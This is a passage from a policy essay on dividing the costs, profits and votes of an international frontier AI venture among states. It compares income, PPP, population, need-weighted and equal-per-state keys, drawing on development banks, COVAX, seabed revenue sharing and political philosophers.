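| China | 20.004% | 0.52% | 30.34% | 26.06% |
| India | 1.106% | 0.52% | 8.52% | 7.51% |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | 0.52% | 0.67% | 0.83% |

Bangladesh's percentage is much higher in the AIIB partly because the United States and Japan are not members and the bank reserves most of its capital for Asian countries. The AIIB also helps poor members by letting them pay in ten yearly instalments, or pay up to half of each instalment in their own currency, rather than by reducing their percentages. This is a better model for a venture that pays dividends, because poor countries keep their full shares.

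Members still have to buy their shares. *Shareholding Formulas in International Financial Institutions* (Gu and Liu 2022) reports that Brazil could have bought 31,810 shares but took only 50, partly because of budget problems. China, by contrast, had been ready to provide half of the bank's capital. It holds 26 percent of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions, which need three-quarters.

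### Market exchange rates and purchasing power

GDP at market exchange rates can mismeasure an economy when prices differ between countries. If a haircut costs $30 in Alta and $10 in Cassia, market-rate GDP counts three haircuts in Cassia as equal to one in Alta. GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) values them all at the same price, which raises the figures for most poor and emerging economies.

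Suppose prices in Boria are two-thirds of those in Alta, and prices in Cassia are one-third. At Alta's prices, Boria's output rises from $1,200 billion to $1,800 billion and Cassia's from $300 billion to $900 billion. The last row of the table shows the average of the two sets of shares, weighted 60 percent market rates and 40 percent PPP.

| Measure of GDP | Alta | Boria | Cassia |
|---|---|---|---|
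| Market rates | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| PPP | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| 60/40 blend | 44.3% | 41.1% | 14.6% |

According to Gu and Liu, the AIIB gave GDP at market exchange rates a weight of 60% and GDP at purchasing power parity a weight of 40%. The International Monetary Fund uses the same blend for GDP, which makes up half of its quota formula. Gu and Liu would reverse the ratio at the Fund to 40/60, which would favour emerging economies.

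Market rates seem better for dividing costs, since chips and data centres cost about the same everywhere and a country has to pay for them in foreign currency. PPP is better for comparing how much people produce and consume. Cassia would probably argue for market rates when members divide the costs and for PPP when they divide ownership. That is self-interested but not necessarily inconsistent, because the two measures suit different purposes.

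But when PPP is used to divide profits, it gives Cassia a larger share because its prices are low, even though low prices already make each dollar of dividends buy more there. If the aim is to help people with little purchasing power, low prices are a reason to give Cassia fewer dollars than it would get at market exchange rates. PPP makes more sense if the aim is to reward a country's contribution to world output.

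### Arguments for owning by GDP

The best argument for dividing profit by GDP may be that GDP tracks each country's economic stake in the venture. A larger economy will usually buy more AI services and have more businesses that depend on them. If customers in Alta provide half of the venture's revenue, returning half of the profit to Alta resembles the dividend that a cooperative shop pays its customers. But members should then use purchases instead of GDP, since the venture's own accounts would record them. GDP would also fail to show the stake of a country like Cassia, which might buy very little AI but depend heavily on call centres that AI could replace, giving it a large stake relative to its income.

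A country's economic stake in the venture may also be a better argument for giving it more votes than for giving it more profit. If its industries depend on the venture, it has good reason to want a say in prices and access. That dependence does not by itself justify paying the country more, particularly if its industries already benefit from using the technology.

GDP is convenient because governments publish it regularly and the founders would not have to value engineers, patents or training data. Population is at least as easy to measure, however, so convenience is not a reason to prefer GDP to population. A GDP formula also leaves political choices to negotiators, and Gu and Liu describe such formulas as starting points for negotiation. For example, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank treats Russia as a regional member, although the UN does not classify it as part of Asia or Oceania.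 Russia received 6.66 percent of the bank's founding capital and Germany 4.57 percent, although Germany's economy was much larger at market rates.

Finally, an income key could secure funding, because it gives the largest shares to states that can afford to invest. Harry Dexter White, one of the main designers of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, objected to giving a small investor the same vote as a country that had paid in a hundred times as much. But his objection supports giving more power to countries that pay in more, and a rich country has the same GDP whether or not it contributes. For raising funds, GDP is therefore useful mainly for deciding how many shares to offer each country at first.

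### Paying by income and owning by another rule

Members could contribute in proportion to national income and divide the profit by population or need. The Chiang Mai Initiative, through which East Asian governments can borrow from one another in a financial crisis, separates contributions from benefits in a similar way. *Members and Voting Power* (2026), published by AMRO, the regional office that monitors the arrangement, lists contributions and borrowing limits. China, Japan and South Korea provide 80 percent of the money and have 71.59 percent of the votes. The Southeast Asian members provide 20 percent of the money but can borrow up to $126.2 billion of the $245.6 billion in total borrowing limits. Indonesia can borrow two and a half times its contribution, while Japan can borrow half of its own.

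This shows that richer states will sometimes accept less than proportional benefits. But borrowers have to repay the loans, and the largest contributors keep most of the votes. Giving away profit permanently is a much bigger concession, and the sums would be larger. At its UN rate of 22 percent, the United States would pay $220 billion of the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects, about 290 times its annual dues for the UN regular budget.

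In the earlier example, Alta lost money because states contributed according to income but were paid according to population. The venture would have had to return $1,000 billion, rather than $200 billion, for Alta to get its money back. The founders can make the offer more attractive by first paying contributors for their capital and risk, then dividing only the remainder by population.

The risky venture from the previous section cost $100 billion and had a one-in-four chance of earning $600 billion, so contributors needed $400 billion of the earnings to break even on average. The table divides that $400 billion in proportion to national income, just as the costs were divided, and the other $200 billion in proportion to population. Figures are in billions of dollars.

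| | Alta | Boria | Cassia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment towards the cost | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Return on capital if the venture succeeds | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Share of the remainder by population | 10 | 40 | 150 |
| Total received if the venture succeeds | 210 | 200 | 190 |
| Average gain, allowing for failure | +2.5 | +10 | +37.5 |

All three countries now gain on average, and Cassia receives almost a third of the earnings after paying a tenth of the cost. Alta would still want something extra for bearing risk, since it has a three-in-four chance of losing $50 billion. If Alta and Boria could build the same venture without Cassia and split the earnings in proportion to what they paid, Alta's average gain would be about $28 billion. Alta would then have a financial reason to accept the smaller gain offered here only if Cassia's participation were worth the difference, for instance because the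 venture needed Cassia's customers or electricity.

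## Equal shares per person, or larger shares for poorer people

When the founders in the last example divided $200 billion by population, everyone in the three countries received $500. A pure population key would divide all the profit that way, while a key weighted by need would give poorer countries more per person.

### The argument from moral equality

The usual argument for a population key is that people, rather than states, ultimately matter morally, and that nobody earns their country of birth. On this view, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them, a person in Cassia has the same claim on the profit as a person in Alta, so each country's share should match its share of the population.

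The philosopher Thomas Pogge set out the first claim in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He held that individual people are the ultimate units of moral concern, that every living person has this status equally, and that everyone, including foreigners, must respect it. On this view, having a government does not give Tuvalu's 10,000 people a claim equal to that of India's 1.4 billion.

Simon Caney defended the claim about birth in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005). Most people think that class or ethnicity should not determine a person's opportunities. Caney argues that nationality is just as arbitrary, so anyone who wants equal opportunity at home should want it worldwide. Charles Beitz had reached a similar view in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) by extending John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place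 in society. Beitz supposed that they also do not know their country. He thought they would agree to share the benefits of natural resources, in case they turned out to live in a country with few. He also thought that trade had made the world a single scheme of cooperation, so they would accept global inequality only where it helped the worst off.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, apply this reasoning to AI. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. They argue that such differences are unfair, that people with good fortune have a responsibility to reduce them, and that sharing the benefits of advanced technology is an effective way to do so. The argument doesn't depend on how the inequality arose, so blaming a country's poverty on its own economic policy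 doesn't refute it. It also applies to people who are not very badly off, if their prospects are worse than others' through no fault of their own.

However, if it is unfair that people in Cassia start life with less, the natural remedy is to give them larger shares than people in Alta. Giving everyone $500 would leave the $74,000 gap in average income unchanged. Beitz's principle also supports larger shares for poorer people, since it favours whichever division does most for the worst off.

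Equal shares are easier to justify if everyone owns the asset in common, as some philosophers believe of land and minerals. But AI models have makers, who will say that they own them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to weaken that reply by arguing separately that developers draw on a shared "tree of knowledge". They do not propose a formula for dividing shares. They accept that some people may have larger claims than others, and reject only the view that the owners of a technology may keep all its benefits.

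### Whether duties of equality stop at borders

Several philosophers accept that all people matter equally but deny that this requires equal shares across borders. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that duties of equality arise only among people who live under the same sovereign. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it must justify to each of them the inequalities those laws produce. No government rules the whole world in this way. Nagel thought that we must help foreigners facing starvation or early death from preventable disease, but not that we must make them our economic equals.

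Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied in 2006 that there are many possible duties between emergency aid and full equality. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization make rules that countries cannot realistically refuse, and Cohen and Sabel think these bodies must at least take account of everyone the rules affect. Arash Abizadeh (2007) questioned Nagel's inference that duties of justice are missing where institutions are missing. If justice requires institutions that the world lacks, that may be a reason to build them.

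An AI venture would complicate Nagel's position. He held that a country's border controls create no duty of equality towards the foreigners they exclude, partly because the country does not ask those foreigners to uphold its laws. But a venture would ask renouncing states to uphold its ban on outside frontier training and enforce it against their own companies. Under Forethought's plan, countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Nagel could answer that the treaty binds only governments, and that nobody claims to rule individuals in those individuals' name. But people who must live under the ban still have a better claim to a share than people who only trade with the states that imposed it.

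Rawls himself rejected Beitz's extension of his theory. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that well-ordered societies must help poorer ones until they can support decent institutions of their own, and that the duty then ends. He imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich as the second, but Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second.

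One objection is that children born in the second country had no say in its choices. Pogge also disputes that countries become poor mainly through their own decisions, because international rules let whoever holds power sell a country's resources and borrow in its name. Rawls's example also concerns wealth that a society has already built up through its own sacrifices. This makes it a good reason to repay Alta for its investment in the venture, but a weaker reason to let Alta keep the profit left after investors have been compensated for their capital and risk.

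David Miller shares Rawls's view that nations are responsible for their choices. He also doubts that anyone can compare opportunities between cultures. If one village has a school but no church, and another has a church but no school, we cannot say whether their opportunities are equal without deciding how much schools and churches matter. This is a serious problem for Caney's principle but not for a population key, which only divides dollars.

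Miller, Nagel and Rawls all accept some duty towards people in severe need. A negotiator who agrees with any of them can, without contradiction, oppose dividing the whole venture by population and support a reserve for the poorest.

### Claims that run out

How large that reserve should be depends partly on when claims of need end. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh examine an argument from human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. They rely on a modest version of human rights that covers essentials such as food, shelter, health and education. The argument is that people who lack these essentials have a claim to a technology, or to the wealth it creates, if that is the best feasible way to provide them.

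They describe this claim as capped, because it exists only while someone's rights are unmet. A person who already has the essentials would need another reason to demand a share.

Suppose the venture earns $1,000 billion a year. About one person in ten, or roughly 800 million people, lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. If they fall short of that line by an average of $1 a day, bringing them all up to it would take about $290 billion a year. The human-rights argument justifies giving them that money but provides no basis for dividing the other $710 billion. Under a population key, each of the world's 8 billion people would get $125 a year, about a third of the $365 that the average poor person lacks.

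A capped claim is therefore better met by paying it first out of the profit than by granting a percentage of the equity. If profit falls to $300 billion, the poorest people still need $290 billion, but a 29 percent stake would pay them only $87 billion. If profit rises to $10,000 billion, the same stake would pay ten times what the argument can justify.

The cap can also change. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that what counts as a minimally decent life depends on the technology of the time. If AI makes excellent medical care cheap, basic care may no longer be enough. Their argument from birth has no cap and applies as long as unchosen inequality remains.

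### Vaccines by population or by need

Governments faced a similar choice in 2020, when they expected COVID-19 vaccines to be scarce. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine partnerships ran COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly. WHO (2020) proposed that every country first receive doses for 3 percent of its population, enough in most places for health and care workers. Deliveries would then continue until each country could cover 20 percent. After that, if supplies were still very short, countries at greater risk would receive doses faster. WHO would judge risk by the spread of the virus, the presence of influenza, the strength of the health system and the number of occupied hospital beds.

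WHO first allocated vaccines by population, largely for practical reasons. Nobody knew where the pandemic would be worst when the vaccines arrived. With a fixed percentage, countries knew what to expect, and WHO hoped this would encourage more of them to join.

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) objected that equal concern for people does not mean treating countries alike when their situations differ. Nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population without asking how many people had HIV. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases:

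1. Doses go where each one would prevent the most years of life lost to early death. The calculation uses the same life expectancy everywhere, so saving a 30-year-old counts equally in Chad and Japan.
2. The allocators also consider how much each dose would reduce poverty and prevent losses of national income.
3. Countries with the highest transmission rates come first, until every country has enough vaccine to stop the virus spreading.

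The evidence on the two approaches is mixed. The modelling study *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* judged that dividing 2 billion vaccine doses by population would be efficient and equitable. But *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* reports that some territories began vaccinating lower-priority groups while others could not fully immunise higher-priority ones. Measures of need are also disputed. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the Fair Priority Model unethically selective and criticises its emphasis on premature death.

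The case for weighting by need is probably stronger for money than for vaccines. People need roughly the same number of doses, although their risks differ, and surplus doses are useless. But $500 is half a year's income for the average person in Cassia and less than three days' income in Alta. Income figures are also available before anyone allocates a dividend, whereas WHO would have had to forecast a pandemic.

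COVAX's population rule did not keep rich countries in the scheme. Many of them bought doses directly from manufacturers, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021), a statement by the scheme's independent allocation group. The group had approved the allocation of only 730 million doses, while people worldwide had received roughly 8 billion. By then COVAX was directing its limited supply, where feasible, to countries with low vaccination coverage. An AI venture would have the same problem if its richest members kept their most profitable AI work outside it, because poorer members' large shares would then be worth very little.

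Emanuel and colleagues accept that governments may put their own citizens first, within limits. They would let a country keep enough vaccine to bring its outbreak under control, then expect it to release doses that could prevent substantial harm elsewhere. Profit has no comparable limit, because a rich country can always use more money, so negotiators would have to set one.

### A key weighted by need

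A simple way to combine population with need is to multiply each country's population by a weight that rises as its average income falls. In the notation used earlier, the quantity for country *i* becomes

*qᵢ = pᵢ × (m / yᵢ)ᵉ*

Here *p* is the country's population, *y* is its income per person, and *m* is the world average income per person. The exponent *e* sets how strongly the key favours poorer countries. The table shows the weight each inhabitant receives.

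| Country's income per person | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the world average | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| The world average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the world average | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

When *e* is 0, income makes no difference and the formula is a population key. When *e* is 1, a person in a country with a tenth of the average income counts ten times as much as a person in a country with average income. When *e* is −1, the formula multiplies population by income per person, which gives national income, so it becomes the income key of the previous section. Negotiators who disagree about income, population and need can therefore argue over the value of *e*.

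The next table applies the formula to the three invented countries, with *m* set to their own average income of $7,500. The figures in brackets show the payment per person from a $200 billion profit.

| Exponent | Alta | Boria | Cassia |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0 | 5% ($500) | 20% ($500) | 75% ($500) |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0.7% ($72) | 6.4% ($160) | 92.9% ($619) |
| *e* = 1 | 0.1% ($9) | 1.7% ($44) | 98.2% ($654) |

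Raising *e* from 0 to 1 takes away almost all of the payment to people in Alta but adds less than a third to the payment in Cassia. Most of the members' inhabitants live in Cassia, so equal shares already send most of the money there and leave little to transfer from the richer countries. Cassia gains far more from replacing an income key with a population key than from replacing a population key with a need-weighted one. It would do well to accept equal shares if a high *e* might drive Alta and its money away.

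National averages also hide poor people who live in richer countries. Suppose half of Boria's inhabitants earn $29,000 and the other half earn $1,000. The poorer half are as poor as the average person in Cassia, but with *e* at 1 the key allots $44 for each of them and $654 for each person in Cassia. This difference is hard to reconcile with the principle that people matter rather than states. If the countries had reliable income surveys, the founders could correct for it by weighting each income group within a country separately and adding up the results.

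### The formula for seabed revenue

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, has studied a formula for sharing revenue that multiplies a country's share of population by a weight for low income. The law of the sea treats minerals from this area as the common heritage of humankind and requires states to share the benefits fairly. The formula reflects two principles set out in the Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022). Shared ownership gives everyone a claim to the revenue, and the special concern that the law requires for developing countries suggests redistribution towards the poor.

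Its original version is the need-weighted key with *e* set to 1. Another version takes the square root of each country's weighted population before converting the results into percentages. The table compares them for five member states.

| Country | Share of members' population | Original formula | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | 5.90% | 3.34% |
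| Pakistan | 3.19% | 5.38% | 3.18% |
| Bangladesh | 2.45% | 3.93% | 2.72% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | 5.41% | 3.19% |

The original formula uses average incomes of $107 for Somalia and $1,916 for India, so it gives each Somali about eighteen times as much as each Indian, though both countries are poor. Income estimates for the poorest countries are often unreliable. If Somalia's true income were twice the estimate, its weight should be half as large. The founders could limit the effect of such errors by choosing a lower exponent or treating all incomes below some floor as equal.

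The International Seabed Authority found that the square-root version produced the least inequality among member states. But it gives India about a third of what a plain population key would, despite India's low income, because the square root shrinks the advantage of a larger population. Countries would also gain by splitting up. If India divided into two equally poor halves, their combined weight would be 41 percent greater than India's. The original formula would give the two halves the same combined weight as India, and it is better for anyone who wants people to count equally except for differences in need.

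Nobody has yet received money under either version. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that commercial deep-seabed mining has never taken place and that its rules are still under negotiation. When revenue comes, it will first cover the regulator's costs and support developing countries whose mineral exports have suffered from seabed mining. An AI venture could have a similar fund for countries whose industries AI displaces.

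The International Seabed Authority's finance committee has worked on sharing rules since 2018. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) records continuing discussion of a common fund, direct and indirect distribution, and conditions on how governments use the money. That month the Authority's council asked the committee to continue its work (International Seabed Authority decision, 2026). Members fund the organisation on a scale based on the UN's. If they adopt either formula, they will contribute according to income and receive according to population and need, as the founders of an AI venture might.

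Unlike AI, seabed minerals were not made by anyone, and a treaty already makes them common property. The argument for redistribution therefore carries over to AI more easily than the argument from shared ownership does.

### Whether governments should hold the shares

A population key sets each state's share by its number of people, but the founders would normally pay governments. If Cassia's share rests on the claims of its 300 million inhabitants, its government is at most their trustee. A dictator who kept the money would receive more for every person he ruled and, under a need-weighted key, more if he kept them poor. Pogge argues similarly that foreign buyers reward coups and help to pay for repression when they treat whoever controls a country as the rightful seller of its natural resources, such as oil.

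The founders could refuse to pay such governments, but that might punish the people who most need help. *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* (Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues, 2021) argues that people should not receive lower priority because their country is less able or willing to distribute vaccines. Emanuel and colleagues point out that some authoritarian governments may distribute vaccines very well. Emanuel's group would impose conditions only in extreme cases, such as when a ruling elite hoards doses. Even then, the conditions would start with later deliveries, not the first.

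Conditions are easier to justify for dividends than for vaccines. A ruler can move money abroad much more easily than refrigerated vaccine, and he can use it to pay an army. The founders could also keep a dividend in a trust until the government accepted independent audits, and the money could still be useful then, whereas someone who dies waiting for a vaccine cannot receive it later. People in urgent need would still suffer from the delay, so the trust might pay aid organisations in the meantime. WHO's plan included a reserve of doses that such organisations could deliver to refugees and others whom governments might not reach.

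Another possibility is to pay individuals directly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention proposals for a "Windfall Trust", which would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for all living people. Equal payments would raise the incomes of the poor by the largest percentage. A payment of $125 would add 11 percent to the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day, but less than 0.2 percent to the average income in Alta. Equal payments would also reach the poor half of Boria, whom the need-weighted key does not account for.

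Whether it is practical to pay each person depends partly on how much the venture earns. Someone would have to identify billions of recipients, stop fraud and decide who collects a child's payment. About 2 billion people have no Internet access. If reaching each person cost $5 a year, delivery would take 4 percent of a $125 payment. But if the venture earned only $10 billion, each person's share would be $1.25, a quarter of the cost of delivering it. The International Seabed Authority expects individual countries' returns from early mining to be very small, and has considered investing the revenue in research and other public goods instead of distributing it.

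Public goods are also a reason to pay governments when the sums are large. A villager with $125 cannot buy a road or a power grid, and a democratic government may reasonably want its voters to decide together how to use the money. Paying people directly might not bypass a bad government, because it could tax the payments or refuse to let the trust operate.

The choice of recipient also affects whether the venture can persuade countries to stop their own frontier work. Governments would sign the treaty and enforce the ban. In a democracy, voters who receive a yearly dividend have a reason to punish a government that puts it at risk. A dictator whose subjects receive all the money has much less reason to comply. The founders might have to pay him something to cooperate. They could justify that payment on the grounds that it makes the world safer, but not by the moral equality of his subjects.

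## Equal shares for every state

A treaty for an AI venture would need governments to sign it, and any of them could refuse. Some might therefore reject any formula based on wealth or population and ask that every state get an equal share.

### Sovereign equality and ownership

The idea that states are equals rests on an analogy with people. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel reasoned that people are naturally equal, and that nations, which live alongside one another like free people without a government, must be naturally equal too, whatever their power: "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant." According to Daniel Lee's *Vattel & Bodin* (2023), international lawyers treat this passage as a major statement of the modern doctrine of sovereign equality. Under that doctrine, differences in territory, population or GDP do not affect a state's legal standing. Article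 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members".

Vattel concluded that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for every other, and that no nation may compel another in matters that the other has a right to judge for itself. Neither conclusion entitles a nation to an equal share of anything. Vattel also thought that nations should contribute to one another's happiness, but only where they could do so without seriously harming themselves. A nation had a right to ask for such help but no right to demand it.

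States can be legal equals and still own very unequal amounts of property, just as citizens with the same rights in court can. Members of the UN General Assembly have equal votes but pay very unequal dues, and China and Bangladesh are still legal equals even though China bought a much larger share of the AIIB. Anyone who argues for equal ownership therefore needs a reason beyond equal legal standing.

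The analogy with people also works badly for dividing profit. A dwarf and a giant are one person each, but states have very different populations, so equal shares for states would give small states more per person than large ones. Vattel himself warned that a rule for individuals can have different results when applied to states, because a state is very different from a person.

### The case for one state, one share

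Equal shares protect small states from domination. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone. If 193 states had equal votes, the United States would need 96 others to agree. A small state has few other defences, since it cannot build a rival venture or impose sanctions that a large state would notice.

The rule is also simple, because the founders only have to count the members. They do not need to choose an exchange rate, decide how much an engineer's contribution is worth or trust a government's census, and no government can enlarge its share by exaggerating its figures.

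A third argument concerns consent. Every state, from Tuvalu to the United States, now has the same legal freedom to train a frontier model. The venture would ask each state to give up that freedom, and no state can sign on behalf of another. If they all give up the same right, they can reasonably ask for equal shares in return.

But Tuvalu could not train a frontier model anyway, so the right to train one is worth much less to it than to the United States. A state that is free to refuse an unequal offer is also free to accept one, as the AIIB's members did. Consent can therefore justify many divisions, and it favours equal shares only if the states agree on them.

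Vattel also made an exception to the rule against compulsion, allowing nations to use force against one that directly attacks the welfare and safety of the others. If reckless AI development counts as such an attack, other states could forbid it without buying anyone's consent. They would have trouble proving it, though, because Vattel held that no nation may pass final judgement on another's side of a dispute.

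### The New Development Bank

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa (the BRICS countries) chose equal ownership when they founded the New Development Bank in 2014 to lend for infrastructure. China's economy was larger than the other four combined. It initially wanted a bigger share, but Brazil and India insisted on equal shares, according to NDTV's *The Biggest Challenge for BRICS Success*. The Moscow Times' *BRICS Bank Foresees 5 Year Ramp Up* (2014) reported that Russia had also proposed 20 percent each. Luo and Yang (2021), in *Equality and Equity in Emerging Multilateral Financial Institutions*, explain that India gave up its bid to host the headquarters in return for equal shares. They call the arrangement unprecedented among such institutions.

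BRICS's *Agreement on the New Development Bank* required each of the five founders to subscribe $10 billion. Of this, $2 billion was cash and $8 billion was a promise to pay if the bank could not otherwise meet its debts. Votes are proportional to shares, and if the bank closes, members will divide the remaining assets in the same proportions. The most important decisions need the support of four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes. China alone therefore cannot block these decisions, although it can block the most important ones at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB).

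Equal shares made the five BRICS countries' New Development Bank smaller. Humphrey (2015) points out in *Developmental revolution or Bretton Woods revisited?* that no founder could contribute more than South Africa could afford, although China had nearly 100 times South Africa's financial reserves. When the same five countries set up an emergency reserve fund, they allowed unequal contributions, and China promised $41 billion and South Africa $5 billion.

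Within months China had also announced the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), offering it $50 billion, as much as all five founders had subscribed to the New Development Bank. By 2021 the AIIB had approved 130 projects worth $45 billion, while the New Development Bank had approved 74 worth $29 billion. Luo and Yang suspect that equal shares partly explain the gap. But the AIIB also had many rich members, which Humphrey expected to earn it a better credit rating and cheaper loans. An AI venture would face the same risk if its strongest member could put its money into another project where it had more control.

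The founders did not extend equal shares to later members. The treaty lets the founders decide how many shares a new member may have, and the New Development Bank's *Capital Structure & Subscription* lists the shares of the first four.

| Member | Share of capital and votes |
|---|---|
| Each of the five founders | 18.76% |
| Egypt | 2.24% |
| Bangladesh | 1.77% |
| Algeria | 1.15% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.04% |

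Bangladesh has more people than Russia but less than a tenth as many shares. With these percentages, the newcomers could not change the result of any vote in which every member took part, because three founders had a majority without them and two founders fell short even with all four. A decision that needed two-thirds of the votes could pass with four founders alone, but not with three founders and all the newcomers.

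The difference in status between the BRICS bank's founders and its other members is permanent unless members amend the treaty. The founders must keep at least 55 percent of the votes, or 11 percent each if they remain equal, and no other member may exceed 7 percent. By contrast, Steil and Walker observe in *Is the BRICS Bank More "Democratic" Than the World Bank?* that the combined vote share of the World Bank's 37 founders has fallen to 49.7 percent.

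Countries still want to join the New Development Bank. Uzbekistan became its tenth member in June 2026 (New Development Bank, 2026). The next month, Zimbabwe's finance minister announced that the bank had admitted his country (Xinhua, *Zimbabwe joins BRICS New Development Bank*, 2026), though *Iran Says It Will Join the BRICS Bank* (Fernández, 2026) still counted ten members in late August. A small share is evidently worth having if it brings access to loans, and a small share in an AI venture might be similarly attractive if it brought access to the models.

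The BRICS founders could have equal shares because there were only five of them and each could pay the same amount. If 193 states split the cost of a $1 trillion training run equally, each would owe $5.2 billion, or $518,000 for every person in Tuvalu. In practice, giving every state an equal share would mean giving some states shares others had paid for.

### Tuvalu and India

Each of the UN's 193 members would own 1/193 of the venture, or about 0.52 percent. From a profit of $1,000 billion, each government would receive $5.2 billion. The table shows that amount per person. If shares were instead proportional to population, every country would receive $125 per person.

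| Country | Population | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $518,000 |
| Iceland | 400,000 | $13,000 |
| Ethiopia | 130 million | $40 |
| United States | 340 million | $15 |
| India | 1.4 billion | $3.70 |

If every state held an equal share, a citizen of Tuvalu would have 140,000 times the stake of a citizen of India. The differences would not follow need either, since Icelanders are richer than Ethiopians but would each get a far larger stake. Protecting Tuvalu from domination might justify giving it a vote as large as India's, but it can hardly justify paying each Tuvaluan half a million dollars.

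Still, equal shares for states would spread ownership more evenly across the world's people than some alternatives. If governments divided the money equally among their inhabitants, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.80, below the 0.90 or more that Bostrom estimates for worldwide stock ownership.

Most governments would also prefer equal shares to a population key. A state gets more under equal shares if it has fewer than about 41 million people, which is 1/193 of the world's population. More than 150 of the 193 states are below that size. If the founders chose between the two keys with one vote per state, equal shares would probably win, even though most people live in countries that would get less.

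### Splitting states and buying votes

Under equal shares, a country that splits in two nearly doubles its people's combined share, from 1/193 to 2/194. The 27 members of the European Union would hold 14 percent of the venture, but only 0.6 percent if they merged into one state. A region of 100,000 people that became independent would receive more than $50,000 per person each year from an annual profit of $1 trillion. This would give small regions a large incentive to attempt secession, even though it is difficult and often bloody.

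The founders could remove the reward for splitting a state by making its successors divide the old share. But then shares would no longer be equal, because a state's share would depend on whether it gained independence before or after the treaty. The founders would also have to decide what counts as a state. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member, so a rule based on UN membership would give it no share.

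Equal votes might also tempt large states to buy the support of small ones. The 97 least populous UN members form a majority of its membership but have less than 5 percent of the world's people. NDTV reported a related worry among some analysts that China could gain influence in the New Development Bank by bringing in friendly countries.

Giving states equal votes but dividing profit by population makes small states' votes much cheaper to buy than if profit were also shared equally, because the price of a vote depends partly on what the seller stands to lose. Suppose a large state wants a policy that would cut the venture's annual profit from $1,000 billion to $900 billion. If every state gets an equal share of profit, the policy costs Tuvalu $518 million a year, so its vote is expensive. If profit is divided by population, the policy costs Tuvalu only $125,000 a year, and a small bribe would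 leave its government better off.

One remedy is to require two majorities, one of states and one of shares or population. A buyer who had collected 97 small states' votes would still have to persuade the larger ones. The New Development Bank uses a similar rule for important decisions, counting both founders and votes.

### Equal votes or an equal minimum

Despite this problem, equal division suits votes better than profit. Sovereign equality concerns a state's authority over its own affairs, and a state that accepts the venture's ban gives up some of that authority. A vote on how the ban works gives a little of it back. Profit ultimately benefits people, and India has far more people than most states.

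Some existing institutions give every state some influence without giving it an equal share of the capital. The International Monetary Fund gives each member the same number of basic votes and adds more according to its financial quota. Humphrey notes that basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total at the World Bank and 20 percent at the Asian Development Bank, and that founders could set the figure higher. Luo and Yang recommend a high proportion of basic votes for the New Development Bank because they think every founder except China would reject votes based purely on economic size.

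The Andean Development Corporation, a Latin American development bank, lets each member country buy one A share, and then as many B and C shares as it can afford. Humphrey explains that every A shareholder must agree to amend the bank's treaty, and 80 percent of them must agree to change its capital structure. Each A shareholder also appoints a director. An AI venture could copy this by giving every state one A share with a say over safety rules and membership, while dividing the profit by a different formula.

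A small equal payment to each state is also defensible, because some of a government's costs barely depend on population. Tuvalu needs officials who understand AI just as India does. The philosopher William MacAskill would divide 5 percent of equity equally by country. A share of about that size could cover those costs and leave most of the profit for people.

### Whether equal control prevents dependence

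Equal control is also meant to answer the criticism that benefit sharing can leave recipients dependent on the provider. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that poorer countries want control over AI and their own AI economies, as well as AI's benefits. They compare AI with global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't receive the resulting products, such as pandemic treatments, despite several international agreements. A country that relied on another's promise to share AI profits could similarly fail to receive them.

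If each state had one vote, recipients could defend their own payments. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, includes more than two-thirds of the UN's members. If its members voted together, they could provide the two-thirds majority that Forethought's plan requires to decide whether renouncing states still qualify for payment.

Equal votes do not give every country engineers or chips. If the venture's data centres and staff were in the United States, the American government could still cut off the other members' access, whatever they had decided. Members could reduce that risk by spreading the data centres among several countries.

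Equal votes would not give every developing country more influence, either. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who do not propose equal ownership, suggest that India might use its huge market to demand access to frontier AI and the means to develop it locally. India would have little reason to give up that leverage for a vote equal to Tuvalu's.

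## Shares in proportion to the AI capability a state gives up

Under the treaty, every state would stop training frontier models on its own. Tuvalu would lose nothing by this, but a country with strong AI companies might lose a whole industry. The founders could therefore give each state a share in proportion to the frontier capability it gives up.

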